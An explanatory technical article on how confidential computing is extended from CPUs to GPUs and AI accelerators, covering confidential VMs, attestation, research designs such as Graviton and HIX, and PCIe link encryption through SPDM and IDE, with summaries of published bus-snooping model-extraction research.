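# Extending Trusted Execution from the CPU to GPUs and Other Devices

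## Why does protecting only the processor leave AI data exposed?

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that keep data private while a computer works on it, even from the people who own and run the computer. Disk encryption protects stored files, and the encryption behind secure websites protects messages between machines, but a program normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents confidential computing as the way to protect data during that calculation. Its main tool is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated place to run code that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter.

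Cloud customers mostly rent a TEE as a confidential virtual machine (VM). A VM is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others under a controlling program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can read everything in an ordinary VM's memory, but it cannot read the memory of a confidential VM. Intel's version is called TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Arm's is CCA. The host, which means the server's operator and the server's own software, including the hypervisor, is considered untrusted.

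A TEE confined to the processor suits AI badly because the processor does little of the work. Suppose a company rents a server to run a language model. A customer's prompt arrives at the network card, which writes it into main memory. The processor converts the text into numbers and sends them to a graphics processing unit (GPU) over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. The GPU's own memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, which were loaded earlier from a disk through main memory and over the same PCIe link. The GPU computes an answer, which returns to the customer by the same route as the prompt. The TEE guards this data only in the processor and main memory, not on the PCIe link or in the GPU.

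### What a confidential VM protects

Each confidential VM has its own temporary encryption key, which no person holds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses this key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. Someone who reads the memory chips gets ciphertext, because plaintext exists only inside the processor.

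Encryption alone would not stop the host from overwriting a page of the VM's memory or replacing it with another, so confidential VMs add access control. AMD's Reverse Map Table records the owner of every page of memory in the system. The processor checks this table when it translates addresses and refuses any access that the requester has no right to make (AMD, 2023). Each entry also has a bit that the VM sets when it starts to use the page. If the hypervisor changes the entry, the hardware clears the bit, and the VM's next access raises an error instead of returning substituted data. Intel's equivalent is the TDX module, a small program that sits between the host and the VM.

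A VM needs some memory that the host can access to communicate with anything outside it. Its memory is therefore divided into private pages, which get the full protection, and shared pages, which the host can read and write. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page, all of the VM's memory starts out private, and the VM marks a page as shared with a bit in its own page tables, so the host cannot expose secrets by relabeling a private page as shared.

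A remote customer still has to distinguish a real confidential VM from an imitation, since the untrusted host started it and supplied its first software. Attestation solves this with a signed report of what hardware and software is running, which a remote party can check. In TDX it proceeds as follows:

1. While the VM boots, the TDX module records measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of its initial configuration, firmware, kernel and boot options.
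2. Software in the VM requests a report and supplies 64 bytes to include in it. These can hold a random number from the party that wants the proof, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. The module adds an authentication code that only the same machine can verify.
4. A separate Intel enclave checks that code and converts the report into a "quote", which a remote party can verify.

A key server can require the attestation quote before it releases the key to an encrypted disk. A model's owner can therefore upload encrypted weights to a rented server and release the key only after the measurements in the quote match the expected values.

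The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For TDX, Intel's security specification for the guest kernel lists the Intel platform, the TDX module and the software inside the VM, but not the hypervisor or the host's operating system. Reshetova and Bilbao point out in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that excluding host software is worthwhile even for customers who don't believe the cloud provider is malicious. Host software is large and offers many points of attack, so a customer who does not depend on it has fewer things that can go wrong.

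### How devices reach memory, and how the host reaches devices

Disks, network cards and GPUs move most of their data by direct memory access (DMA). The driver, the software that operates the device, gives the device a memory address and a length. The device then reads or writes that memory without going through the processor's cores.

Unrestricted direct memory access (DMA) would let a device that serves one VM read the memory of another. The IOMMU, a translation unit between devices and memory, prevents this. It converts the address in each DMA request into a physical address and blocks requests for pages outside the VM the device is assigned to. It uses page tables to do this, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor writes those tables. The IOMMU therefore protects VMs from faulty or malicious devices, but not from a malicious hypervisor, which can change the tables to redirect a device's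 requests.

Software controls a device through memory-mapped I/O, in which the device's control registers, and often part of its own memory, appear as ranges of ordinary addresses. The base address registers (BARs) in the device's PCIe configuration set where each range, or window, begins, and reading an address inside a window reads from the device. The host normally configures these windows, so with an ordinary GPU the hypervisor can read weights and prompts out of GPU memory without touching the encrypted main memory.

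The first generation of confidential VMs shut all devices out of private memory. On AMD's processors, the IOMMU checks the same ownership table as the processor, and the hardware treats every device request as if it came from host software, so a request for a private page fails. Intel's design gets a similar result with memory keys, each identified by a number that forms part of the physical address. For an ordinary encrypted VM, the hypervisor writes the VM's key number into the IOMMU's tables so that DMA uses the right key (Intel, 2022). TDX reserves the private key numbers for the TDX module, so the hypervisor cannot use them, and the original module had no function for setting up the IOMMU on a VM's behalf.

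Excluding devices from the trusted computing base was a reasonable default because a VM had no standard way to verify which device it was connected to or what firmware that device was running. The host could also reprogram the device at any time, and the wiring and any PCIe switches between the VM and the device were outside the trusted computing base too.

### Why disks and network cards can manage with ciphertext

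Because devices cannot access the VM's private memory, all traffic between them and the VM has to pass through a shared region called a bounce buffer. To send data to a device, the VM copies it into the buffer, and the device fetches it by DMA. The device writes incoming data to the buffer, and the VM copies it into private memory. Bounce buffers are older than confidential computing. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* page, they were first used for devices that could produce only 32-bit addresses and so could not reach memory above 4 GiB.

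Linux sends all DMA in a confidential VM through bounce buffers, so existing drivers run without changes. But the processor must make an extra copy for every transfer, and the VM must set aside memory at boot (by default about 6% of the total, up to 1 GiB). A single buffer holds at most 256 KiB. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 GB, so the VM must read it from disk in more than half a million pieces.

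The host can read anything in the copy that was not already encrypted. The processor decrypts the bytes as it reads them from private memory and writes them to shared memory without encrypting them with the VM's private key, so data that is plaintext to the VM's software is also plaintext in the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that anyone in the system can gain access to these pages and that confidentiality depends on the contents already being encrypted, so another layer has to encrypt the data before it is copied.

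Software has done this for network and storage traffic for decades. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind secure websites, and Linux Unified Key Setup (LUKS) is the usual disk encryption on Linux. The table shows how they apply to the prompt and the weights on a server with a confidential VM and a GPU that has no protection of its own. This assumes that the customer's TLS connection ends inside the VM. If the operator ends it earlier, such as at a machine that distributes requests among servers, the prompt is exposed before it reaches the VM.

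| Stop | State of the data | Who holds the key | Who could read plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | TLS ciphertext | The customer's device and the VM | Nobody on the server outside the VM |
| Disk | LUKS ciphertext | The VM, once attestation succeeds | Nobody on the server outside the VM |
| Bounce buffer, incoming | The same TLS or LUKS ciphertext | As above | Nobody on the server outside the VM |
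| Private main memory | Ciphertext under the VM's memory key | The processor's memory controller | Nobody outside the VM |
| Processor | Plaintext | – | Software inside the VM |
| Bounce buffer, toward the GPU | Plaintext | – | The host |
| PCIe link | Plaintext | – | Anyone with a tap on the link |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | – | The host, through the GPU's address windows |

A network card only has to deliver packets, and a disk only has to return the bytes it stored. Both can handle encrypted data without a key because they don't need to interpret it. The host can still observe when messages arrive and how large they are, but it can't read their contents, which are encrypted between two endpoints outside its control.

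### Why a GPU cannot

A GPU multiplies the prompt's numbers by the model's weights, and Gu and colleagues note that the code and data for this must ultimately be in plaintext in the GPU's memory. An ordinary GPU cannot use weights that the VM encrypts before placing them in the bounce buffer, so the VM has to leave them in plaintext, and the host can then read them in the buffer, on the link and in GPU memory. The answer is exposed in the same way on its way back, until the VM copies it into private memory and encrypts it for the customer.

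Intel concludes that even when a VM's own policy includes a particular GPU in its trusted computing base, the encryption used for disks and networks does not let the VM hand computation to that GPU. The GPU must take part in the protocol, with its own keys and the hardware to use them. Commands need protection as well as data because, as AMD notes, host software can also see a VM's accesses to an untrusted device's registers.

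To bring a GPU inside the trust boundary, a VM needs evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware, which the SPDM protocol can provide. It also needs an encrypted path to the GPU, which can come from the PCIe feature IDE or from encryption by the GPU itself. Neither measure stops a hypervisor from reading GPU memory directly, so the GPU also has to close its address windows to the host.

### Neural networks rebuilt from bus traffic

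Before vendors built such protections, two research groups ran experiments to work out how much an attacker could learn from the unprotected links. They used different evidence and recovered different information.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, considered a developer that sells a model installed in a machine at the customer's site. They assumed that the host and the GPU were well protected and that only the PCIe link between them was unprotected. They attached a commercial protocol analyzer, which records PCIe packets, to machines with three NVIDIA consumer GPUs (the GT 730, the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 2080 Ti). They targeted three image classifiers, ranging from about 274,000 parameters to about 15 million for a version of VGG16.

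The weights crossed the link in plaintext, so the difficulty was interpreting the recorded traffic. NVIDIA does not publish the format of its GPU commands. Processing a single image produced about one to four million packets returning data for read requests, and only 1% to 2% of all captured packets were useful. The packets also contained no labels for the neural network's layer types. The researchers first studied networks they already knew and found that each type of layer runs a characteristic GPU program. They used these programs as a reference table for interpreting traffic from an unknown network.

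Processing one image exposed enough to rebuild each network, including its weights, in 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the three copies exactly matched the originals' scores of 98.25%, 93.59% and 91.45%. The copies lacked dropout layers, which operate only during training and so can't be detected when a finished model runs.

These networks were small even in 2020. The analyzer could store 4 GB in each direction, and VGG16, a larger network of about 500 MB, generated slightly more traffic than that. At the same ratio of traffic to model size, roughly eight to one, a 140 GB language model would produce over a terabyte. Zhu and colleagues pointed to analyzers with 64 GB of storage and proposed capturing a model a few layers at a time, though they had not tried it. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate the attack on models of today's size, but the limit was the analyzer's storage,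 since the traffic was unencrypted. A hostile hypervisor would not need an analyzer, because it could read the same weights in the bounce buffer. The researchers named encrypting PCIe traffic as the first defense and noted that the GPUs then on sale had no hardware for it.

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that does not require reading any data. The attacker uses only the addresses of memory accesses, the amount of data read and written, and the time each GPU program takes, so the attack also works when the data is encrypted. It recovers a network's architecture (its layers, their order and their connections) but not its weights. The method comes from speech recognition. Like a single sound in speech, a single GPU program is ambiguous, but some layers follow others far more often than chance, so the whole sequence narrows down the possibilities. The group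 trained a recognizer on 8,500 randomly generated networks, with a fifth held back for validation, and tested it on well-known designs.

The researchers measured error as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted list of layers into the true one, divided by the length of the true list, so 0 is a perfect match. The error rate was 0.017 for VGG19, 0.040 for ResNet34 and 0.144 for NASNet, a large and irregular network. To show that a stolen architecture is useful to an attacker, they used it to craft adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer that the attacker chose. These images fooled the target 75.9% of the time, against 14.6% to 25.5% for images built with unrelated architectures. A fairer comparison may be with an attacker who guesses the right family of networks, which worked 43% of the time.

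The evidence here is weaker than for Hermes in one respect, because Hu and colleagues emulated the bus tap with the GPU's built-in performance counters instead of placing a real one. They ran the experiment on an NVIDIA K40. They did add random noise of up to 30% to the measurements, which raised the average error from 0.08 to 0.16. The full attack also needs the address traffic between the GPU and its memory. On the K40 that traffic runs over a circuit board, but current data-center GPUs have their memory inside the chip package, where a tap is much harder to place. The PCIe link would still expose the timing of GPU programs and the sizes of copies.

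Encryption therefore hinders Hermes more than DeepSniffer. Gu and colleagues write that encrypted memory and PCIe traffic now make both attacks more challenging. That understates the effect on Hermes, which depended on reading the weights, whereas DeepSniffer was designed for encrypted data. Disguising memory addresses would be a stronger defense, but in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, a 2019 preprint of the DeepSniffer work, Hu, Liang and colleagues estimated that it can multiply memory traffic by up to ten. They expected dummy traffic to help little because the recognizer tolerated noise well. Some leaks do not involve a link between devices. *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes a system that recovers a model's architecture from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at a distance of several meters, even through walls.

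### Which attackers the protection has to withstand

A threat model states what an attacker may do and which attacks a design does not address. Gu and colleagues' threat model for a confidential VM with a GPU assumes that the attacker may control the boot firmware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the peripheral devices, and may have access to the server's main memory, in person or remotely. The attacker may also record and alter traffic on the link to the GPU, change the GPU's settings through management tools, replace its firmware, move it from one VM to another, or unplug it. A customer's data should stay confidential and unaltered despite these attacks.

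The host can feed a VM false input as well as eavesdrop on it. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that the host controls data in transit between a VM and its devices and can attack both the secrecy and the freshness of that data, for example by returning an old version of a disk block instead of the current one. It can also send malformed messages that a driver inside the VM may mishandle. Drivers written to trust hardware were not designed for this. TLS and LUKS do not help against malformed messages, because these target driver code rather than the customer's data. Well-formed input can also do harm. A host might report the wrong time to the VM, or feed predictable values to its random number generator and so weaken the keys it generates.

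Denial of service is out of scope. The host allocates processor time, memory and network capacity and can withdraw them at any time, so no confidential VM can be guaranteed to keep running.

Attacks that open a chip package are also out of scope, including attempts to probe its internal wiring or the high-bandwidth memory packaged beside the GPU's processor. Gu and colleagues reason that dense layers of packaging make such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That reasoning depends on the attacker's skill and budget, and someone with a good laboratory and several spare chips might weigh it differently.

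## How did researchers first bring accelerators inside the boundary?

A GPU depends on its driver for isolation. The driver assigns GPU memory pages to each program, writes the page tables that enforce the assignment, and fills the GPU's command queues. If the driver belongs to an untrusted operating system, the host can map one customer's page into another customer's program without tampering with the PCIe link. The research designs differ mainly in which component takes this control away from the driver.

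The earliest designs relied on Intel SGX, a TEE that protects part of a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM.

### Graviton: a GPU that checks its driver

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) gave final control over the GPU's page tables to its command processor, the unit that fetches commands and passes them to the GPU's other engines. The driver still chooses where in memory to put things, but it has to send a request to the command processor to update the page tables.

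Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region. In the protected region it can allocate space but cannot see the contents. Only the command processor can reach the hidden region, which holds encryption keys and a table of who owns each protected page. The table does the same job as AMD's Reverse Map Table and takes up about 0.2% of GPU memory. A program uses the GPU as follows:

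1. Software in the program's enclave sends the GPU a public key. The command processor creates a command queue with its own encryption key and returns that key, encrypted, in a signed attestation report.
2. The enclave checks the report. From then on it encrypts every command and numbers it with a counter, so the host cannot forge, drop, replay or reorder commands unnoticed.
3. When the driver asks to map a page, the command processor looks up the owner and refuses if the page belongs to another program. It also sends the enclave an authenticated summary of the mapping, which shows whether the data will land in protected memory.
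4. The enclave encrypts the data, the GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, and a small program on the GPU decrypts it in place.

This stops a hostile operating system or hypervisor, as well as someone tapping the PCIe link. The customer still has to trust the processor's TEE and the whole GPU package, including its firmware and memory. Side channels are out of scope, but Hunt, Jia and colleagues demonstrated in *Telekine* an attack on GPU TEEs that uses the timing of GPU programs.

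Graviton never ran as designed, because outsiders cannot program the command processors in NVIDIA's GPUs. Volos and colleagues instead emulated the new commands on a GTX Titan Black with open-source drivers. Each command triggered interrupts, and kernel code on the host carried it out. The checks therefore ran on the same host they were meant to constrain, so the experiment could estimate Graviton's overhead but not test its security.

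The reported overhead was 17% to 33% on three workloads. The 17% figure is for a small image classifier and assumes a hardware engine for decrypting commands, which did not exist. In emulation without that assumption, the classifier's initialization, testing and training phases ran 73%, 57% and 53% slower.

### HIX: a driver inside an enclave

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, a design that leaves the GPU unmodified and changes the processor and the PCIe root complex, which connects the processor to its devices. HIX moves the core of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into its own enclave.

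Two hardware changes give the driver's enclave sole control of the GPU. When software tries to use the GPU's address windows, the processor checks that the request comes from that enclave and that the addresses match those the enclave registered. The root complex also freezes the registers that set the windows and the route to the GPU, so the host cannot divert commands to another device. If the host kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until the machine restarts, which clears the GPU's memory.

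In HIX, data transfers pass through main memory that the host can read, so the customer's enclave encrypts the data and a program on the GPU decrypts it. HIX does not protect against physical attacks on the PCIe link or GPU memory. GPU memory holds plaintext, and an attacker with special hardware could inject packets into the link to command the GPU directly. HIX also rules out direct PCIe transfers between GPUs.

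The prototype combined an emulated processor and root complex with a real GTX 580. Jang and colleagues chose this card, which has 1.5 GB of memory, because their open-source driver supported it. Nine benchmark programs ran 26.8% slower on average, but the slowdown depended heavily on how much data each program moved. Multiplying the largest matrices took 47.8 seconds instead of 44.9, while adding matrices of the same size took 4.9 seconds instead of 2.1.

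Neither Graviton nor HIX was sold in its original form, but commercial products include the main ideas of both. NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode blocks the host from accessing a region of GPU memory and encrypts communication with the TEE, as Graviton does. The driver runs inside the customer's TEE, as in HIX. TDISP, the PCIe protocol for admitting a device to a confidential VM's private memory, likewise locks the device's configuration before admitting it. These similarities don't prove that the vendors took the ideas from these papers.

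### Checking software on an unmodified GPU

Designs that need new hardware can't protect the GPUs people already own. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim gave this as a reason existing systems had not adopted such designs, and proposed building the protection from processor enclaves alone. Two other software approaches are SAGE, which times the GPU, and Honeycomb, which inspects the programs the GPU runs.

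*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses an SGX enclave to send random challenges to a checking program on the GPU. The program computes a checksum over its own code, reading it in an order that depends on the challenge and keeping the whole GPU busy. A tampered version would either return the wrong checksum or need extra instructions to fake the right one, which would take longer. If the right checksum arrives quickly enough, the enclave accepts that the genuine program is in control. The two then agree on an encryption key, and the checking program verifies the customer's code and launches it, after which the code runs at its normal speed.

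The group tested this on an NVIDIA A100. The alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds, and the shortest run with one added instruction took 0.4966 seconds. That is enough to detect the change, but the margin is only 0.0002 seconds. The enclave also has to know the GPU's exact model and clock speed.

This result came from a version with a known vulnerability. An attacker could run an altered checking program while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. Code that rewrites itself as it runs defends against this, but the A100 could not reload the changed instructions fast enough. Its utilization fell from 99% to 75%, leaving the idle capacity an attacker needs to hide extra work. Another variant restored full utilization, but computing the expected answer took 2,337 seconds on the Intel test machine. The prototype thus never combined tight timing, protection against this attack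 and a practical checking time. Ivanov and colleagues also had to trust the GPU driver and its supporting software, which ran outside the enclave.

A check before launch also cannot detect an attack on code that is already running. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) reproduced an attack in which malicious input overflows a buffer in a genuine GPU program and redirects its execution. WarpGuard detects this by recording the program's execution path. However, it trusts the operating system and driver, so it does not protect against a hostile host.

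*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed each GPU program before it ran to prove that it could not reach memory outside its allowed regions. In one example, each thread writes one four-byte number to an array. With at most 32,768 threads, the program can write to at most 128 KiB, so every write is safe if the array starts at least that far below the end of the region. The developer supplies such conditions along with the program. A validator uses them to prove from the machine code that every access stays within bounds, and a monitor checks at each launch that the actual values meet them. If a program reads an address from memory and then uses it, the validator cannot predict the address, so the developer has to add a check that runs with the program.

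Two monitors remove the need to trust the driver. One runs in the customer's confidential VM and lets only validated programs start. The other runs beneath the driver, intercepts its access to the GPU and tracks page ownership, much as Graviton's command processor does. This cuts the trusted software to about 83,000 lines of code, compared with 1.5 million for Linux with its AMD driver. While modeling how the driver should behave, the group found five bugs in it, which AMD's developers confirmed and fixed.

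On a real AMD RX 6900 XT, the language model BERT ran 2% slower, and training a small GPT model was not measurably slower. The largest slowdown among the 23 applications was 27%, for an image-processing program. Matrix multiplication suits the method because its memory accesses are so regular that the validator needs no extra checks. The security result is less complete because Mai and colleagues assumed a trusted path for commands to the GPU and GPU memory that an attacker could not tap, and they had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the VM that holds the second monitor.

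### Building the protection into the chip

Two of Graviton's designers later worked with a chip maker, which let them test on real silicon. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, added security hardware to Graphcore's GC200, an AI processor with 1,472 small cores and about 900 MB of memory on the chip. Their additions took up less than 1% of the chip:

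- A security controller on the same board holds a secret identity and signs attestation reports.
- A trusted mode shuts the host out of the cores' memory and the chip's settings. The only way out is a reset, which wipes both.
- Encryption engines between the PCIe link and the cores handle data at the link's full speed.

This arrangement needs no TEE on the CPU. The model's developer compiles the whole training job in advance and uploads it encrypted, and the data owners upload encrypted data. Each party checks the attestation report and then releases its key to the security controller. The chip fetches and decrypts the data in blocks of up to 1 KB and returns an encrypted trained model, so the host handles only ciphertext. This works because the compiler fixes all of an IPU program's data movements in advance, whereas a GPU takes instructions from the host's software throughout a job.

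The customer must trust the chip, the security controller and the compiler. On standard training workloads, the protection increased running time by less than 5%, and training was up to 17 times faster than on a processor protected by SEV-SNP. These measurements are stronger evidence than an emulation can give. However, the prototype does not encrypt the links between IPUs or the link to the security controller, so an attacker with physical access could tap them. Larger models need more chips and therefore more unencrypted links. Holding the 140 GB of weights from the earlier example would take more than 150 chips. Vaswani and colleagues called the extensions experimental and wrote that a product would need significant further work.

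GuardNN is a design for neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips specialized for neural networks. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) reports that GuardNN signs fingerprints of a run's input, weights, instructions and output. The customer can tell afterwards if someone interfered, but the design does not prevent the altered run. Its developers built the prototype on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

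### Arm: one memory region, two sets of rules

Arm's CCA keeps a table that records whether each block of memory belongs to ordinary software, a confidential VM or trusted firmware. An accelerator on the same chip can use a VM's private memory if its accesses comply with the table. The original specification did not extend this access to PCIe devices, so a VM would have to exchange data with them that was encrypted in software. In *ACAI*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2023) counted three copies and four encryption or decryption steps for each transfer.

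ACAI avoids most of this work by using two tables at once. The table for the processor's cores blocks all ordinary software, including the hypervisor, from accessing a shared region. The table for devices marks the same region as ordinary memory that they may use. Since this would let every device access the region, ACAI also uses the IOMMU's page tables to assign each part of it to one VM and one attested device. The VM and its accelerator can then share plaintext after a single copy, while hardware encrypts main memory and the PCIe link to protect against physical taps. The customer has to trust Arm's firmware, the accelerator and the driver inside the VM.

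No processors with CCA were on sale, so Sridhara and colleagues tested ACAI in Arm's simulator with a GPU and an FPGA. They estimated an average overhead of 0.7 times native execution, presumably a 70% slowdown, compared with 49 times for software encryption. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the overheads reported for Graviton and HIX, which also encrypted data in software. Those were in the tens of percent, either on average or for individual workloads. However, the workloads differ, and simulators don't measure speed reliably. Removing copies and software encryption surely reduces overhead, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

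El-Hadedy describes two related Arm designs that verify each accelerator task before starting it. CAGE does this with a trusted monitor in CCA, and StrongBox does it for GPUs with TrustZone, Arm's older security extension. Arm's own architecture has since added direct device access, so a confidential VM can now admit a device to its private memory.

### Guarding an accelerator from outside

A separate circuit can inspect the traffic of an accelerator that has no security features. In ccAI, an FPGA between the host and an unmodified accelerator filters every PCIe packet and checks its integrity for a confidential VM. ShEF wraps an accelerator on a cloud FPGA in a layer that encrypts and authenticates its traffic. El-Hadedy points out that both systems check each message separately, so an accelerator may already have received part of a job when a later message fails.

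WADJET holds back an entire job until it has been verified. Software on the test system normally starts a matrix multiplication with 12 separate register writes, which set values such as the addresses and sizes of the matrices. In WADJET, a trusted authority on a separate board encrypts and authenticates the complete list of writes, together with a sequence number. A gate in the FPGA verifies the list, checks that the number is newer than any it has accepted, marks the approval as used, and only then makes the writes itself.

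In tests on a Zynq-7020 board running a language model, El-Hadedy found that the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or replayed. The gate delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds. Its guarantee holds only if a trusted party controls the gate's key and the FPGA's reset and configuration, and it does not cover physical attacks. The gate also leaves the data unprotected, so a host that can read main memory could still copy the weights and prompts unless the gate is combined with a system such as ccAI.

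## How does a device prove its identity and encrypt its PCIe link?

Graviton and the Graphcore prototype each had their own way of setting up encryption keys. A server that accepts devices from many manufacturers needs a common method, and two standards now provide it. A device uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) to prove its identity and firmware state and to set up a secure session. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is the PCIe feature that encrypts and authenticates packets in hardware. It began as an optional addition to PCIe 5.0 and became part of version 6.0.

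According to *PCIe Security*, a guide for Linux driver developers, the device authenticates itself over SPDM, then the two sides open an encrypted session and exchange the IDE keys inside it. Hardware at both ends of the link uses those keys to encrypt every packet IDE covers. The device's driver runs unchanged.

### From certificate to encryption keys

SPDM comes from the DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. SPDM also works on connections other than PCIe. On PCIe, its messages pass through Data Object Exchange, a mailbox in the device's configuration registers. The processor's side writes a request into the mailbox and reads the reply from it. This is slow, but authentication needs only a few short messages.

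A trusted component on the processor's side, which the PCIe standards call the TEE security manager, makes the requests:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, on the features they support and on the cryptographic algorithms.
2. The device returns its certificates. The first contains the device's public key, and each is signed by the next authority in a chain that ends with one the requester already trusts.
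3. The requester sends a random number, and the device signs it with a private key that no other device has. The signature shows that the device holds the key in the certificate and that nobody recorded the answer earlier.
4. The device returns signed measurements of its firmware and configuration, which the requester compares with known good values.
5. Each side sends the other a temporary public value, and both calculate the same secret from the two values. An eavesdropper who sees both values cannot calculate it. The device signs this exchange too, so a host that carries the messages cannot substitute a value of its own.
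6. A final pair of messages confirms the secret, and the two sides derive the session's keys from it.

*Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) counts three mandatory pairs of messages and 14 optional ones in SPDM 1.1, so a device can comply with SPDM without being able to report measurements or open a session. Intel (2023) is stricter and requires devices that work with confidential VMs to authenticate their identity, report measurements and provide a secure channel.

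The session then carries the IDE keys. *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) explains that the two sides can keep the session open and use it later to replace both its own keys and the IDE keys. Sending the IDE keys through the session also ties the device's identity to the link. A host could answer the challenge in step 3 by forwarding it to a genuine GPU in another machine while a counterfeit sits in the slot. But the genuine GPU would then receive the IDE keys, and the counterfeit could not decrypt the link's traffic.

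The root port, which connects the processor to PCIe at the other end of the link, needs the same keys. Whoever installs the keys could read the traffic, so Makaram and Harriman count the agent that sets up the session as part of the trusted computing base. In ACAI, the Arm design, Sridhara and colleagues assigned session setup to Arm's trusted monitor and required that only the monitor could configure the root port, because a host with access to those settings could install keys of its own choosing or turn encryption off.

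### What IDE does to each packet

A PCIe packet has a header, which gives the packet's type and destination, and usually some data. Goncalves (2023), in *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)*, places IDE between two existing hardware layers. The transaction layer above it builds packets, and the data link layer below it sends them across one link and resends any that arrive damaged.

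IDE uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, with 256-bit keys. AES turns the key and a number called the initialization vector (IV) into a random-looking string of bits. The hardware combines this string with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips each data bit where the matching bit in the string is 1. The receiver produces the same string and flips the bits back. AES-GCM also computes a 96-bit message authentication code (MAC), or authentication tag, from the key, the IV, the header and the encrypted data. An attacker who alters a packet has a one in 2⁹⁶ chance of guessing the new MAC.

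This is safe only if the IV never repeats under the same key. If two packets with data P₁ and P₂ used the same random-looking string S, the attacker would see P₁ ⊕ S and P₂ ⊕ S. XORing these cancels S and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂, so an attacker who guessed part of one packet could work out the same part of the other. The IV therefore contains a counter. In the layout Makaram and Harriman give for Compute Express Link (CXL), a related standard that lets processors and devices share memory, the counter takes up 64 of the IV's 96 bits. At a billion steps per second, it would run for more than 500 years before repeating. Each end keeps its own copy of the counter, so the IV is never sent over the link.

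One counter for the whole link would not work, because PCIe lets some packets overtake others. It has three classes of packet:

- Posted requests, mostly writes to memory, get no reply.
- Non-posted requests, mostly reads, need a reply.
- Completions are the replies.

For example, a write may pass a read that is stuck in a queue. With a single counter, the receiver would wrongly treat the reordering as an attack. Each of the three classes therefore has its own key and counter in each direction, for a total of six keys. *Securing platform link with encryption*, a patent document, also gives each class its own key and counter.

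Separate counters cannot show the order of packets in different classes. This matters because PCIe's ordering rules forbid a read from overtaking an earlier write, since the read might then return old data. IDE therefore also counts posted requests. In *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect*, a patent application for a similar scheme, a packet can carry the number of posted requests sent since the last packet of another class. The receiver can compare this with the number that have arrived. According to *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices* (Soni, 2021), these counters are meant to reveal reordered or deleted packets.

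IDE leaves parts of each transmission readable, and some parts unprotected altogether:

| Part | Hidden from a tap on the link? | Does IDE detect changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | Yes |
| Header (type, address, length, sender's ID) | No | Yes |
| Link sequence number and checksum | No | No |
| Control messages between the two ends of a link | No | No |

Switches need the header to deliver the packet, but PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt a small part of the header (Design & Reuse, *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*, 2024). This option hides part of the address and the fields that mark which bytes a request covers, to make it harder to infer secrets from headers.

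### One packet from GPU to memory

Suppose a GPU writes 256 bytes of an answer to main memory, and the counter for posted requests in that direction stands at 41.

1. The GPU's transaction layer builds the packet, with the destination address in the header.
2. The IDE hardware adds a short readable prefix that identifies the encrypted stream and the set of keys in use.
3. It encrypts the 256 bytes with the key for posted requests and an IV containing 41, attaches the MAC, and advances its counter to 42.
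4. The data link layer adds a sequence number and a checksum and sends the packet.
5. The root port's data link layer verifies the checksum and strips off what the sender's link layer added.
6. The root port's IDE hardware calculates the MAC with its own counter, which also stands at 41. The two MACs match, so it decrypts the data, passes the packet on and advances to 42.

Now suppose an attacker has put an interposer, a circuit that can record or change traffic, on the link and sends the same packet again. The attacker can give it a valid sequence number and checksum, because IDE does not protect those. But the root port now calculates the MAC with 42, gets a different result and rejects the packet. If the attacker deletes a packet instead, the next one fails the check, because the sender calculated its MAC with a counter value one ahead of the receiver's. Ordinary retransmission does not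 cause false alarms, because the data link layer handles it before packets reach the IDE hardware, so that hardware receives each packet only once.

Soni writes that any IDE error, such as a failed check, puts the stream into an insecure state and invalidates its keys, so the two sides must set up new ones before encryption can resume. In the CXL version, the device must also erase its secrets or block access to them. An attacker can therefore stop a job by corrupting a single packet, but IDE, like confidential VMs, is not designed to prevent denial of service.

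Keys can also change without interrupting the link. The hardware holds two sets of keys, and the K bit in the prefix indicates which set the receiver should use. The trusted component loads new keys into the idle set, and then the sender flips the bit to switch to them.

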